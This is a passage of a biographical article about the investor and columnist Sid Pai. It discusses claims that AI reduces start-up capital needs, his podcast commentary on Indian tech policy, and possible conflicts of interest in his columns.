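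Other investors soon made similar observations. Ben Savage of Clocktower Ventures told Fortune (2025) that companies were reaching scale with far fewer employees than before. Sam Tidswell-Norrish, formerly of the private equity firm Motive Partners, said founders could now build a dating app in a day, which had once taken years and millions of dollars. He concluded that "Capital intensive businesses don't exist anymore", which is wrong. Siana's own portfolio includes a company testing a cancer drug and another making batteries, and AI-written code does little to reduce the cost of a clinical trial or a factory.

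Cheaper software development also has a drawback for founders, because competitors can build the same product just as cheaply. Budd (2026), writing on a personal blog, agreed that AI lets tiny teams stay independent for much longer, but thought investors would have to look harder for companies that rivals could not easily copy. He also saw investors investing earlier while saving their money for fewer, larger bets. If he is right, many start-ups will need less capital, but venture investing as a whole may not shrink. Pai's argument is most convincing for an ordinary software company before it starts spending heavily on sales.

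### Podcasts and policy

Pai has also discussed policy on podcasts. In January 2021, days after Joe Biden became US president, he talked on *EP 8 Sid Pai gives tips for tech entrepreneurs and more* about what the change of government might mean for Indian technology companies. He discussed the H-1B visa, which lets American employers bring in skilled foreign workers. Indian IT providers have relied on it to place staff near their American clients, so he knew the issue from his consulting work. Tighter visa rules would push the providers towards the local hiring he had recommended in 2008.

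In the same episode, Pai discussed how Reliance's proposed purchase of shops from the struggling Indian retailer Future Group would affect online commerce. India's securities regulator had just approved the deal, which Amazon was trying to stop. Pai also talked about vaccine passports, which would let people prove they had been vaccinated against Covid-19.

By early September 2024 Pai had appeared on the weekend edition of The Core Report, hosted by the financial journalist Govindraj Ethiraj. The other guest was Nitin Seth, chief executive of the technology services company Incedo. They discussed whether India was using AI to solve real problems and how to measure AI's value. Seth spoke about business uses, and Pai focused on data policy, the rules on who may collect, share and use data. Both had a commercial interest in the subject, since Incedo sells technology services to companies and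 Siana invests in AI start-ups.

Pai's columns are media commentary rather than a formal role in making policy. Siana's biography calls him a "respected newspaper columnist" but lists no role on a government committee or in an industry body. The policy roles that Entrepreneur lists belong to his namesake at 3one4 Capital.

### An investor writing about investment

As an investor, Pai has a stake in some of what he writes about. The clearest case is his 2018 article with Goel, which ended by calling for venture capital and private equity to support Indian science. Siana was probably still raising its fund at the time, so the two partners stood to gain if investors who read the article agreed. Mint's note named the firm and its focus on deep science, which was enough to alert a careful reader, but did not mention any fundraising.

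Pai had made the same case in Mint before the paper linked him to Siana, so he probably did not invent it to promote the fund. His 2018 article with Goel promoted their field, but there is no sign that it promoted their holdings, since none of the start-ups they praised is among Siana's known investments.

His choice of sources is a more serious weakness. Pai wrote that he had known SID's chairman, C. S. Murali, for a long time, and both the first column and the 2018 article relied heavily on Murali and his colleague C. V. Natraj. Two of the four companies singled out at the end of the 2018 article came from SID's incubator. This access gave Pai details that few columnists would have had, such as the incubator's dependence on charitable money. But readers heard mainly from people who wanted more investment, and hardly at all from investors who had turned such companies down.

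The conflict in the March 2025 column is harder to judge. Telling founders that they need less venture capital seems to go against Pai's own business, but smaller funding rounds would hurt Siana less than they would hurt a large fund, because Siana usually invests only $1-3 million. Smaller rounds might even let it buy a bigger share of a company. Siana also backs companies whose main costs are scientific, and these will still need outside money. Nine months after the column appeared, Siana invested in CoreOps.AI, which sells AI software to large companies.

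That investment suggests Pai believed what he had written about AI, but it also gave him a reason to keep writing it. Readers can see from the mention of Siana in his byline that he is an investor, but not which companies he has backed. When he writes about AI software, naming any relevant holdings would be more useful to them than giving the size of his old outsourcing deals.
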